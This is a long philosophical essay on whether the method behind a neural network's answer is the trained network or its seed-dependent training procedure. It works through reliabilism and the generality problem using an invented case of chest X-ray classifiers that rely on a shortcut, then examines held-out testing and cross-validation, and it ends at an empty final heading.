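# Is a neural network's belief-forming method the trained network or the training procedure?

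## What would count as a neural network's belief-forming method?

Many epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, think that whether a belief is knowledge or is reasonable to hold depends on how the believer came to have it. If two people share a true belief, one may know it while the other only guessed right. A theory built on this idea needs an account of the "method" or "process" behind a belief. For people, the account usually starts from ordinary words such as vision, memory or guesswork. For a neural network, a computer program that gets its abilities from training on examples, there are at least two candidates. One is the trained network that gives the answer. The other is the partly random training that produced this network and might have produced a different one.

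### Judging a belief by how it came about

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example in 1948. A man looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. He "acquires a true belief as to the time of day" (quoted in OpenStax's *Knowledge*), but he doesn't know the time. *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2015) compares a case like Russell's with an ordinary one. Someone naps every afternoon between four and five, and when she wakes she looks at a clock that she knows has always worked. Today she wakes at 4:30 and the clock shows 4:30. In the ordinary case the clock is running, while in the other a fleck of dust stopped it exactly twenty-four hours ago.

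Her belief is true in both versions, and everything looks the same to her. But she knows the time only in the version with the running clock, because that clock connects her belief to the time. If she had woken at 4:31, the running clock would have led her to believe it was 4:31, but with the stopped clock she would still have believed it was 4:30.

Whether a belief is justified, like whether it is knowledge, depends partly on what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiedly believes two things that together entail a third. He also believes the third, but out of wishful thinking. Although he has good grounds for this belief, it is unjustified because those grounds had no part in producing it.

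Philosophers have turned these judgements into general conditions, three of which matter here. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified when the type of process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. A belief is *safe* when it could not easily have been false, given the method the believer used. A belief is *sensitive* when the believer would not have held it by that method if it had been false. Process reliabilism allows justified beliefs to be false, but no false belief is safe or sensitive, and these two conditions are proposed requirements for knowledge. Beddor (2026) remarks in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that talk of "methods" and talk of "processes" seem interchangeable, and the two words mean the same thing below.

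None of the three definitions includes a rule for identifying the method. In the stopped-clock case, Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes the process as forming beliefs from clock displays. That process is reliable because most clocks run, so on this description the napper has a justified belief and bad luck with her surroundings. But it is equally true to describe the process as reading *this* clock, which gives the wrong time at every moment of her nap hour except one. Epistemologists call the task of picking the right description the generality problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson, one of safety's main defenders, concedes that safety faces this problem too.

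### Weights, training and seeds

A neural network that reads X-rays is a long calculation. It takes in the brightness of every point in an image, multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, and outputs a probability that the patient has a certain disease. The numbers it multiplies by, often millions of them, are called *weights*.

Training sets the network's weights automatically. It starts from weights that are at least partly random, runs the network on images with known diagnoses, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. If L(w) is the average error with weights w, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small step size. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of images, so the order of the images affects the final weights.

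A network's starting weights and the order of its training data are chosen at random. A computer makes these choices with a formula that starts from a number, the *seed*, and the same seed gives the same choices. The *training procedure* consists of the network's architecture (the layout of its layers), the data and the learning algorithm, but it does not fix the seed. A *training run* carries out this procedure once and produces one trained network.

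Researchers sometimes change the seed to test how much a result depends on it. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, repeated the last stage of training with three new seeds and kept every other setting the same. It scored the models by AUC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the four models' scores hardly changed. A third model, CheXWorld, scored 0.616 with the original seed and averaged 0.579 with the new ones.

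Developers estimate how a network will do on new patients by testing it on images kept out of training. The share it gets right is its *held-out accuracy*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, split the patients of two American hospital systems into 70% for training, 10% for tuning the settings and 20% for the final test. Held-out accuracy is a good guide to future performance only if future images resemble the held-out ones.

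Once a network is in use, its weights usually stay fixed. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls such a network "locked", as opposed to an "adaptive" one that keeps learning. No training takes place when a locked network answers, and the image and the weights together determine the answer.

### One hundred X-ray networks

High held-out accuracy can hide a serious fault, and some of the clearest cases involve chest X-rays. The best pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, but only 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. The drop is probably partly explained by the difference in pneumonia rates between the training systems, which were 34.2% of images in one and 1.2% in the other. Networks could identify which of the two systems an image came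 from with over 99.9% accuracy, and ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network can therefore score well on such data with little information about the patients' lungs. Zech and colleagues could not fully assess which other factors contributed.

A feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the data is called a *shortcut*. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) notes that performance may look high at first and then degrade once the shortcut is gone. A typical shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested MedCLIP, a newer model that combines images with medical text,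 the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812), though they still found signs of shortcuts. One manufacturer's scans in their data also had an "R" in the corner, and the researchers could not tell whether the suspicious pattern in those scans came from a local feature such as the letter or from the scanner's background noise.

In an invented example, a company trains 100 networks to detect a disease in chest X-rays, using the same training procedure with a different random seed each time. Each network is right on 95% of ordinary test images. Seventy are *sound networks*, which rely on features that bear on whether the patient is ill. The other thirty are *shortcut networks*, which rely on a small scanner mark that accompanies the disease in the company's data, perhaps because one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular machine. The test images were held out from training but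 come from the same hospitals, so the mark accompanies the disease in them too, and the company can't use the test scores to tell the two kinds of network apart.

A new hospital then adopts the system. The hospital's scanners leave no mark, and half the patients it X-rays are ill. A shortcut network would classify everyone there as healthy and be right 50% of the time, while a sound network would still be right 95% of the time. The company deployed a sound network, but didn't know which kind it was.

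These numbers are much cleaner than real ones. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues did worse in Indiana but still better than chance, and a real network may well rely on a mixture of good and bad features. The example separates them so that only one thing is in dispute. Given an image of an ill patient at the new hospital, the deployed network correctly answers "ill", using features that indicate the disease. Thirty other networks from the same training procedure would have answered "healthy" for the same image.

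### The network view and the procedure view

Neural networks may not have beliefs, but what follows assumes that they have beliefs or states similar enough to them. A reader who doubts this can replace "belief" with "answer" throughout.

On the *network view*, the method behind the deployed network's belief is the fixed trained network, so what counts is how that network does, or would do, with other patients. On the *procedure view*, the method is the training procedure, including the runs that might have happened, so the thirty shortcut networks count even though none of them is in use. Reliability at the new hospital is therefore 95% on the network view and lower on the procedure view, which includes the failures of those thirty networks. Neither name is standard. Goldman and Robert Nozick, who introduced the sensitivity condition in 1981, stated their conditions for human believers, and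 both views extend those conditions to neural networks.

The network view is attractive because the trained network produces the diagnosis when the X-ray comes in. It also fits how philosophers already write about machine learning. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. In the X-ray case, this definition of reliability fits the trained network, whose diagnoses can be true or false, but not the training procedure, whose outputs are networks and so are neither. Vandenburgh likewise equates the chance of forming a true belief from a model with that model's accuracy over the relevant situations, without considering the models that other seeds would have produced.

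The clock cases suggest the same answer. *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* explicitly states that an alternative to the napper's situation is not close enough to matter if the clock's mechanism differs from its actual one. The article discusses only clocks and people, but by analogy, the X-ray case should keep the deployed weights fixed and vary the patient.

The procedure view is attractive partly because reliabilists, as Beddor explains, hold that a belief's history, including the factors that caused it, determines whether it is justified. They reject "time-slice" theories, on which only the facts at the moment of believing count. Training is surely a large part of why the network answered "ill", so counting only the finished weights as the method seems to go some way back towards a time-slice theory.

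The closest parallel in the technical literature to the contrast between the two views is in *The MultiBERTs*, where Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", one particular trained model, from the "procedure" that made it. They warn that findings about the artifact may not hold for the procedure. So that others could check, they retrained the language model BERT 25 times, with different starting weights and a different order of data. Their work gives the procedure view only limited support, because they wanted to know what researchers may conclude about a way of training models. Someone can share their caution about general conclusions and still think that a particular answer's epistemic status depends on the network that gave it.

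The stronger reason to favour the procedure view is that the company seems to have got lucky. In a variation on the clock example, a shop sells 100 clocks that all keep good time in a warm room, but 30 of them stop in the cold. A woman who doesn't know about the fault happens to buy one of the other 70, takes it to an unheated cabin and reads the correct time from it. She seems to know what time it is, since her clock is running and would have shown a different time had it been later. But it also seems that she could easily have been wrong, since she could easily have bought one of the 30 that stop.

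On the network view, luck in the draw of the seed affects which method the believer ended up with, much as a person may be lucky to have been born with good eyesight. On the procedure view, that luck is part of the method and counts against the belief. Vandenburgh does place luck inside the belief-forming process when a model depends on the wrong features, such as a Covid detector that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders. But that claim concerns a network that relies on a shortcut, and the deployed network is sound. A defender of the procedure view who wants to count the draw of the seed as part of the process too has to show that the process behind a belief about this patient had already begun during training, before anyone had taken the patient's X-ray.

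## Where in time does the method begin?

A patient at the new hospital has an X-ray, and a second later the deployed network outputs "ill". The company trained that network a year earlier. To judge whether the process behind the output is reliable, a reliabilist must first decide whether it began with the X-ray or with the training. Epistemologists have written far more about the related problem of how to say what kind of process produced a belief, and the argument about time grew out of that problem.

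### One event, many types

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who can tell common trees apart. She looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Light reaches her eyes and causes events in her optic nerves and brain that lead to the belief. That particular sequence happens only once. Reliability is a tendency, and it makes little sense to ask what a single event tends to do, so reliabilists consider a *type* of process, which can occur many times.

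But Smith's sequence belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of judging that a maple is near because something looks just like a maple leaf, which is much more reliable. Because Smith is looking through a pane of glass, it is also a case of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. Until the reliabilist says which type counts, she cannot use her theory to evaluate Smith's belief.

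The network's answer on Tuesday is likewise a case of a neural network classifying an X-ray, of this network classifying an X-ray from the new hospital, and of this network classifying exactly this image. Olsson (2011) explains in *The Generality Problem Naturalized* that a solution has to avoid two errors that Feldman identified in *Reliability and Justification* (1985). The first is to choose a type so narrow that it has only one instance, which makes it perfectly reliable if the belief is true and perfectly unreliable if the belief is false. "This network classifying exactly this image" comes close to being that narrow. The second is to choose a type so broad that it groups beliefs of obviously different quality, as "a neural network classifying an X-ray" groups the answers of sound networks with those of shortcut networks.

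One of Conee and Feldman's three requirements for a solution is that it be principled, so that a general rule picks the type and the philosopher doesn't choose afresh in each case. They compare a reliabilist without a rule to someone who explains horse races by saying that "the suitable type of horse" wins, and who identifies the suitable type by looking at the results. Feldman had already warned, in a passage that Bishop (2009) quotes in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, that one can first decide whether a belief is justified and then describe the process to match. Bishop's own example is Paula, who does a few thousand simple sums from noon to 4:55 and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. "The processes that produced Paula's beliefs between noon and five" is a very reliable type, but its reliability doesn't justify her optimism.

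The rule must also give defensible verdicts, which rules out a principle that assigns a type to every belief but implies that Paula is justified. And it must be consistent with reliabilism. A rule with just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might sort beliefs correctly, but the sorting would depend entirely on a prior notion of good evidence. For the X-ray network, the description of a type may therefore mention the lung shadows that the network responds to, but it may not describe them as good grounds for the diagnosis.

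Conee and Feldman think that no proposal meets all three requirements. They add in a note that a perceptual process could begin at the skin, at the start of conscious experience, or at the experience's external cause, and that their argument doesn't depend on the choice. The choice probably doesn't matter for Smith's maple tree. In the X-ray case, an earlier starting point could make the process include a year of training, and therefore the networks that other seeds would have produced.

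### Processes of different lengths

A reliabilist evaluates a belief by first identifying the particular process that produced it and then assigning that process to a type. The usual generality problem arises at the second step. Weatherson (2012) argues in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that the first step also allows more than one choice, because processes of different lengths can end in the same belief.

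Weatherson gives the example of a man who travels from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. His last step completes a walk from the subway station, a trip on public transport from the airport, and the whole journey from Michigan. If he finds his way around Manhattan easily but is bad at getting to airports on time, the walk is a reliable process and the whole journey isn't. Weatherson argues that it is ill formed to ask whether his *arrival* resulted from a reliable process, because only a way of getting to the apartment from some starting point can be reliable. If beliefs are like arrivals, reliabilists are wrong to speak of *the* process behind a belief, and would be wrong even if they knew the right type for every process.

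Weatherson doesn't discuss neural networks, but the example is easy to apply to them. The answer "ill" is the result of a one-second calculation and also of a longer process that began with random weights and included training. At the new hospital, the shorter process is more reliable because the longer one could have produced a network that relies on a shortcut. If the reliability required for justification lies between the two, the answer comes from both a process that meets the standard and one that doesn't.

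Perhaps a better description of the short process would remove the conflict. Weatherson considers someone who hears an astrologer say that Napoleon Bonaparte will win the 2013 US presidential election, believes it, and deduces that there will be a US presidential election in 2013. The short process, deducing obvious consequences, is reliable, while the long one, believing the consequences of astrological predictions, is not. But the 2013 deduction started from a belief that an unreliable process had produced, and if we include that in the description, the short process is as unreliable as the long one. A better description can also make a process count as more reliable. A physicist's unrigorous mathematics may look unreliable in isolation, but it belongs to a kind of reasoning that the norms of her science allow and that may be very reliable.

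A defender of the procedure view could try this repair on the X-ray network by describing the one-second process as "running a network from a procedure that often yields shortcut networks". The answer would then take on the procedure's poor record. However, the astrologer case depends on the earlier stage passing on a belief, and reliabilists already have a reason to ask where an input belief came from. On Goldman's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an inference justifies its conclusion only if the premises were justified. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, describes a similar rule for memory, on which a recalled belief isn't knowledge unless a reliable process originally formed it, however good the person's memory is. Training passes on a set of weights. If weights are less like premises than like good or bad eyesight, these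 rules don't cover them, and the new description of the one-second process needs some other defence.

There is also a case in which Weatherson thinks the repair fails. Suppose a woman trusts a thermometer (Weatherson speaks only of a device) that is reliable, though she has no evidence that it is. She sees that it reads 20 degrees, concludes that the temperature is 20 degrees, and deduces from these two beliefs that the thermometer was accurate this time. Each step looks reliable. In *A Reductio for Reliabilism*, an earlier draft, Weatherson (2009) has the believer do this 26 times and conclude that the device was right every time, without ever having compared it with anything else. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and most find it absurd that anyone could gain a justified belief this way.

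Hilary Kornblith defended reliabilism by arguing that the process as a whole is unreliable, because a broken device would have earned the same perfect record. Weatherson agrees that the long process is unreliable, but points out that the short one, the final deduction, is still reliable. If a reliabilist holds that a reliable process produces justified beliefs and an unreliable process produces unjustified ones, then the woman's belief is both justified and unjustified.

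To avoid this problem, the reliabilist would have to find a description on which the final deduction is unreliable. In the astrologer case, the reliabilist could blame an earlier bad step, but here every earlier step is reliable. Weatherson sees three more obstacles. First, the reliabilist would be restricting what people can learn by deduction, and such restrictions are hard to motivate. Second, the restriction would have to be sweeping, because the woman could just as easily deduce that either the thermometer was accurate or it will snow tomorrow, and her method seems to support that conclusion no better. Third, the description would have to be the most natural one available, but the reliabilist has to reject the obvious candidate, which is deduction from premises that reliable processes produced.

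Weatherson presents this as a serious challenge, not a refutation, and notes in the 2009 draft that a reliabilist can avoid the contradiction by giving up the first rule, for instance by requiring evidence as well as reliability. The case does show that the length of a process can matter even when each part has an obvious type. But it gives less support to counting training as part of the method. The reason for looking at the longer process is that most people already think the bootstrapper's belief is unjustified. There is no such agreement about a correct answer from a sound network that could have been a shortcut network.

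### The start comes before the breadth

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons calls the two problems "horizontal" and "vertical" individuation. Horizontal individuation determines which beliefs come from the same process, and vertical individuation determines how far back in time the process goes. His solution to the generality problem, which takes its types from cognitive psychology, addresses only the horizontal problem. He sets aside two vertical questions as controversial and separate: whether remembering something includes the original formation of the belief, and whether an acquired process must have been acquired reliably.

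Which part of a process's track record counts is a separate question from both dimensions. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, calls it the "temporality problem". Storm forecasts have become more accurate with better instruments and may become less accurate if the climate grows more erratic, so the reliability of forecasting depends on the years one includes. The same question arises for an X-ray network when a hospital replaces its scanners: does the process behind each answer start with the image or with training?

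The network view and the procedure view disagree about when the process starts, as well as how broad its type is. Suppose it starts when the image arrives. The weights are then already in place, just as the clock in the unheated cabin was already on the wall when its owner looked at it. One can still broaden the type to include other networks, most naturally by grouping together those that get from an image to an answer in the same way. This type includes the other 69 sound networks but not the 30 shortcut networks, which work differently.

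Including those thirty as well means grouping networks by origin. It is hard to see why a shared origin should matter more than a shared way of working unless the origin is part of how the belief came about. So a defender of the procedure view must show that the method begins early before arguing about how broad it is.

The same point applies to language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word), and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The same weights can therefore give a right answer to a question on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. If a model gets a question right in eight samples out of ten, the two failures count against it on the network view, because sampling happens while the model is answering. The draw of the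 training seed is just as random, but the network view leaves it out because it happened earlier, and this difference in timing is what separates the two views.

### Six candidates

Methods can differ along two dimensions, so there are more than two possible methods. The table lists six and shows when each process starts and which features its type holds fixed or leaves open.

| Candidate method | Start | Fixed | Open |
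|---|---|---|---|
| One pass on one input | Arrival of the input | Weights and input | Nothing |
| The fixed network | Arrival of the input | Weights | Input |
| The network with its prompt, sampling and tools | Arrival of the question | Weights, standing instructions, sampling settings, available tools | Question, sampled words, results from the tools |
| Training with the seed open | First random choice in training | Architecture, data, learning algorithm | Seed, input |
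| Training with the data resampled too | Collection of the data | Architecture, learning algorithm, source of the data | Choice of examples, seed, input |
| Training plus the developer's choice among runs | First random choice in the first run | Training procedure, number of runs, rule for choosing | Seeds of all the runs, input |

The first candidate runs into Feldman's single-case problem. The second is the network view as it applies to a locked X-ray classifier.

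For a language model, the second candidate usually leaves out too much, because the model's answer also depends on the *prompt* (the text it receives, including any standing instructions from the developer) and on tools such as a search engine. Including these hardly changes when the method begins, but it makes it less clear which parts belong to the method. Conee and Feldman raise a similar problem about eyesight. When someone makes a judgement that relies only on telling black from white, the mechanism could be her whole visual system, the part that responds to black and white, or only the portion of that part that was active. Likewise, when a model with a search engine answers a question without searching, one could count the search engine as part of its method or leave it out.

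The fourth candidate is the standard procedure view. The 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues retrained differ from one another in their random initial weights and the order of their training data.

The effect of resampling the training data depends on where the new data come from. If the company had collected images from different patients at the same hospitals, the scanner mark would still have accompanied the disease, and training would probably still have produced networks that relied on it. If it had used other hospitals, there might have been no mark to rely on. Both count as training the same kind of network on another sample of chest X-rays, so anyone who doesn't count the particular dataset as part of the method still has to say which population the sample comes from.

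The last candidate matters because developers often train several networks and keep one. Suppose that each run has a 30% chance of yielding a shortcut network, and that a company trains five networks and deploys the one with the best score. If it scores them on held-out images from its own hospitals, all five do equally well and the choice is no better than random. If it scores them on images without the scanner mark, it deploys a shortcut network only if all five runs produce one, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The deployed network could have exactly the same weights in both cases. On the network view, its answers would then have the same epistemic standing, but if the method includes the developer's choice, the method is poor in the first case and excellent in the second.

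The choice among training runs may not be part of the *network's* method. Gerken suggests that one reason to include a remembered belief's origin in the method is that the believer's own mind formed the belief, but people chose among the runs, and the network had no part in that choice.

### Leaving the seed open

Counting training as part of the method is not enough to reach the procedure view's verdict. If the deployed network came from seed 41, the long process is an instance of this type: train with this architecture, this data, this algorithm and seed 41, and then classify an X-ray. Anyone who repeated the training with that seed would get the same network. (The copy may differ slightly, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order and round them differently.) This long process is right 95% of the time at the new hospital, just as the network is. The thirty shortcut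 networks came from other seeds, so they don't belong to this type.

If we define the training procedure to include its exact seed, it is nearly as narrow as the network. Someone could then agree that the process began a year ago and still reach the same verdict as the network view. Everything that counts against the deployed network comes from leaving the seed unspecified.

One argument for leaving the seed open is that it is an arbitrary number. Conee and Feldman remark that nobody thinks a belief's justification depends on the day of the week or the colour of the believer's socks, and "seed 41" looks similar. But Smith would have recognised the maple on any day of the week, whereas a different seed might have given the company a shortcut network. If a type should include whatever made a difference to the belief, it should include the seed.

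A defender of the procedure view can reply that seed 41 has no general connection with soundness. With a few more images in the data, the same seed might produce a shortcut network. This is a good reason for a company to ignore the seed when it estimates how its next run will turn out. It is less clearly a reason to ignore the seed when judging an answer from a run that ended a year ago, because the seed has already had its effect on that run.

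She could say that the type should leave open whatever was determined by chance. But chance also partly determined which patients came to the company's hospitals while it was collecting images, and which hospital owned the scanner that leaves a mark. If chance is the reason, the type should leave the data open too, which moves her from the fourth candidate to the fifth. To leave open the seed but not the data, she needs a rule that separates them, and under Conee and Feldman's first requirement, she can't choose where to stop by looking at the resulting verdict.

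## How does a network's reliability differ from its training procedure's?

If every run of a training procedure produced an equally reliable network, reliabilists wouldn't need to decide whether the method includes the seed, because the answer "ill" would come from an equally reliable process either way. In the X-ray example, the network and the procedure are equally reliable for some groups of patients but differ greatly in reliability for others.

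### Two averages

A reliable process mostly yields true beliefs, and "mostly" needs a range of cases to count over. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the standard choice in statistical learning theory, which equates a model's reliability with its accuracy on cases from the same distribution as its training data. Other ranges are possible. Let D be any range of images, together with how often each kind of image occurs in it. The reliability of a network with weights w is then

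R(w, D) = the probability that the network classifies a random image from D correctly.

Each seed s leads to a network with weights w(s). The reliability of the training procedure A is the average over seeds:

R(A, D) = the average of R(w(s), D) over all seeds s.

In the process behind the second formula, we train a network with a random seed and then show it a random image. This process outputs diagnoses rather than networks, so a reliabilist can apply her theory to it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) defines error in the same two steps. A network's error is its chance of a mistake on a random example, and the training algorithm's error is the mean of that chance over repeated runs that differ only in their seed.

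Statisticians often average over the training data as well as the seed. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) defines an algorithm's risk as its expected error when both are new. This corresponds to a belief-forming method that doesn't specify the training data either. If the new data came from the same hospitals and included the scanner mark, this average might be close to the average over seeds alone. None of these writers is concerned with justified belief. The claim that such an average is the reliability that counts comes from the procedure view.

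### The choice of images

On the company's ordinary images, all 100 networks are right 95% of the time, so the procedure's reliability is also 95%. At the new hospital, the deployed network is still right 95% of the time, but the procedure's reliability is 81.5% (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815).

If 80% of the images in the range are ordinary and 20% come from the new hospital, a shortcut network is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. The procedure's reliability is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 92.3%.

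| Range of images | Deployed sound network | A shortcut network | Training procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| New hospital | 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| 80% ordinary, 20% new hospital | 95% | 86% | 92.3% |

Reliabilists don't usually say how reliable a process has to be, but suppose the standard is 90%. On the network view, the deployed network's answer about a patient at the new hospital is justified whichever of the three ranges we use. On the procedure view, the same answer is justified if we measure reliability over the mixture, but not over the new hospital alone. When a share p of the images comes from the new hospital, the procedure's reliability is 0.95 − 0.135p, which falls below 90% once p exceeds about 37%. So someone who holds the procedure view must also choose a range before she can evaluate the answer, and that choice affects her verdict as much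 as the choice of method does.

If all training runs produce networks that are equally reliable on a range of inputs, reliabilism gives the same verdict whether the method is the trained network or the training procedure. This may be common for ordinary images, since Jordan found that standard image classifiers trained with different seeds had nearly the same true accuracy on images like their training data, and differed more on other images. The two views can then disagree only if the relevant range includes unfamiliar images. It could do so even if it is narrow, as some philosophers want it to be. Stefan Buijsman, for instance, requires reliability only in a local range of circumstances around the actual input, but that range could consist entirely of cases from the new hospital, where the two views differ most.

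The procedure view can also be the more lenient one. Suppose the company had deployed one of the thirty shortcut networks. At the new hospital, that network would do no better than a coin toss, but the procedure's reliability there would still be 81.5%, because the procedure is the same whichever network it produces. If the standard for justification were 80%, the procedure view would count the network's answers as justified. A defender could say that a good procedure produced a bad network by bad luck. I find that hard to accept when the network classifies every patient there as healthy. Counting its answers as justified seems worse than wrongly denying justification to a sound network's answers.

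### One patient at a time

The range can be as small as a single image. If all seventy sound networks correctly classify one ill patient and one healthy patient at the new hospital, the ill patient gets the right answer in 70 of the 100 runs and the healthy patient in all 100.

A locked network's reliability on one image is either 0% or 100%, which is the single-case problem again. The procedure view seems to do better here, because the share of runs that classify an image correctly can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In one of Jordan's experiments, 21,736 of 60,000 networks, or 36.2%, classified a particular photograph correctly. Averaging this share over all the images in a range gives the procedure's reliability over that range, since we can average over runs or images first and get the same result.

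But the healthy patient shows why we must consider other patients as well as average over seeds. All 100 networks classify him correctly, so the procedure scores 100% on him, but thirty of them are right only because they call everyone at the new hospital healthy. We can detect that flaw only by asking how the thirty would classify someone who is ill. The procedure scores 70% on the ill patient, although the deployed network used the same kind of evidence for both patients.

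The share of runs that give an answer can also be evidence about the patient. Jordan builds on *class-wise calibration*, a property that earlier researchers had found to hold approximately for trained networks. For example, of the images that 30–40% of the networks classify as cats, 30–40% are cats. Where this holds for X-rays, a doctor could treat the share of runs that answer "ill" as the probability that the patient is ill.

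It fails at the new hospital. If the sound networks made no mistakes there, the networks from 70% of runs would answer "ill" for every ill patient and none would for a healthy one, so a 70% vote would mean that the patient was certainly ill. In either case, we can consult the other networks as we might consult other doctors, without assuming that they are part of how this network reached its answer.

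### What a held-out test measures

The company estimated its network's accuracy from held-out images. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, explains what such a test guarantees. For a fixed classifier, each random test image is like a toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the classifier's true error. With m test images, the observed error rate will, with probability at least 1 − δ, lie within

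√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

of the true one. (The same bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities.) With 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4.3 percentage points. If the network gets 950 of them right, the company can be 95% confident that its true accuracy on such images is between 90.7% and 99.3%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a tighter interval, roughly 93.5% to 96.3%.

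The seed doesn't appear in the formula. Langford assumes only that the test images are independent draws from D and that whoever chose the classifier had no knowledge of them. The classifier needn't come from training. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, remarks that for this purpose one could obtain it by interviewing an expert. A held-out test therefore estimates R(w, D), the reliability that matters on the network view.

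The guarantee holds only for the D that supplied the test images. The company's images came from its own hospitals, so the 4.3-point margin doesn't apply at the new hospital. Grote and colleagues add that the guarantee concerns the chance of drawing a misleading sample. An unrepresentative sample can still mislead. The guarantee also requires that the developer not use the test images to choose among networks. If the company tested all 100 networks on the same 1,000 images and advertised the highest score, that score would tend to be too high.

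Researchers often use a held-out test to support a conclusion about the training procedure. Luo and Barber give the example of researchers who report that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, performs well on some problem after testing only one model fitted with it. Luo and Barber distinguish the question of how well a fitted model performs (EvaluateModel) from the question of how well the algorithm performs (EvaluateAlg), and prove that the second can be impossible to answer even when the first is easy.

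Luo and Barber consider tests that treat a training algorithm as a black box. The tester can run it as often as she likes, on any data she can put together, but can't look inside it. She also wants a guarantee that holds for every possible algorithm and data distribution, for example that the test will pass a bad algorithm at most 5% of the time. Luo and Barber show that such a test will rarely pass a good algorithm unless the tester has many times more data than one training run uses. In their example, there are two equally common labels, the tester only wants to know whether the algorithm beats guessing, and she has one more data point than a training run needs. Even if the algorithm is perfect, no such test can pass it more than about 10% of the time.

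The company can still measure the average over seeds by keeping the data fixed, training networks with as many new seeds as it can afford, and testing each one. The theorem also holds for algorithms with no randomness of their own, so the obstacle is a shortage of fresh training data. This difference gives the company a practical reason to study the seed separately from the data, but it doesn't settle whether a belief's justification depends on the seed and not on the data.

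Very stable algorithms are an exception. If leaving out one of n training examples changes the error by much less than 1/n on average, the fitted models all have nearly the same error, so testing one of them is enough. Luo and Barber say that the distinction between their two questions then essentially disappears. For the same reason, the network view and the procedure view would agree about such an algorithm's reliability.

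### What cross-validation estimates

When images are scarce, a company may not want to set many aside. *Cross-validation* lets it use every image for both training and testing. In the ten-fold version, the company divides its images into ten parts, trains a network on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It averages the ten results and then usually deploys an eleventh network, trained on all the images, rather than any of the ten it tested.

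Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for a simple kind of model, the cross-validation average is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on other data sets from the same population than of the deployed model's error, which is what we want to know. Their proof concerns ordinary least squares, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) by minimising the squared gaps between the line and the data. The fitted model's true error depends only on the line's position, while the cross-validation result depends only on the gaps that remain after fitting. If the inputs are held fixed and the noise in the data is normally distributed with constant variance, these gaps carry no information about the line's position.

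Suppose two researchers have the same inputs but measure the outcomes independently, and each fits a line and runs cross-validation. Bates and colleagues point out that the first researcher has no reason to prefer her own cross-validation result to the second's when estimating the error of her own line.

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and even for linear regression the difference becomes negligible if the number of input features stays fixed while the data grow. Cross-validation is also still useful for judging a particular model, and Bates and colleagues construct confidence intervals for that purpose. But the theorem shows that a developer can run a standard check on "the model" and get a figure closer to the procedure's reliability across resampled data than to the model's own. This would be hard to notice in the X-ray example, because the mark accompanies the disease in all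 ten parts of the data and every figure would be about 95%.

Which reliability figure people want depends on how they will use it. Dietterich describes a company that trains a classifier for blood cells and sells it as part of an instrument. That company should look for the most accurate classifier. A company that sells an email program which learns to recognise each user's junk mail has to choose a learning algorithm, because the program will train a different filter on every customer's computer. The X-ray company is like the blood-cell company, since it trained a network once and sold the result.

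When there is too little data for a separate test, Dietterich says, researchers often estimate how accurate an algorithm's classifiers usually are and use that to predict the accuracy of the classifier they have. This is sensible, and both views can accept this use of the procedure's reliability. If the company knew only that 70% of its runs yield sound networks, its best estimate of how often the deployed network will be right at the new hospital would be 81.5%. But the network is in fact right 95% of the time, and on the network view, that accuracy determines whether its answers are justified.

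### "Probably approximately correct"

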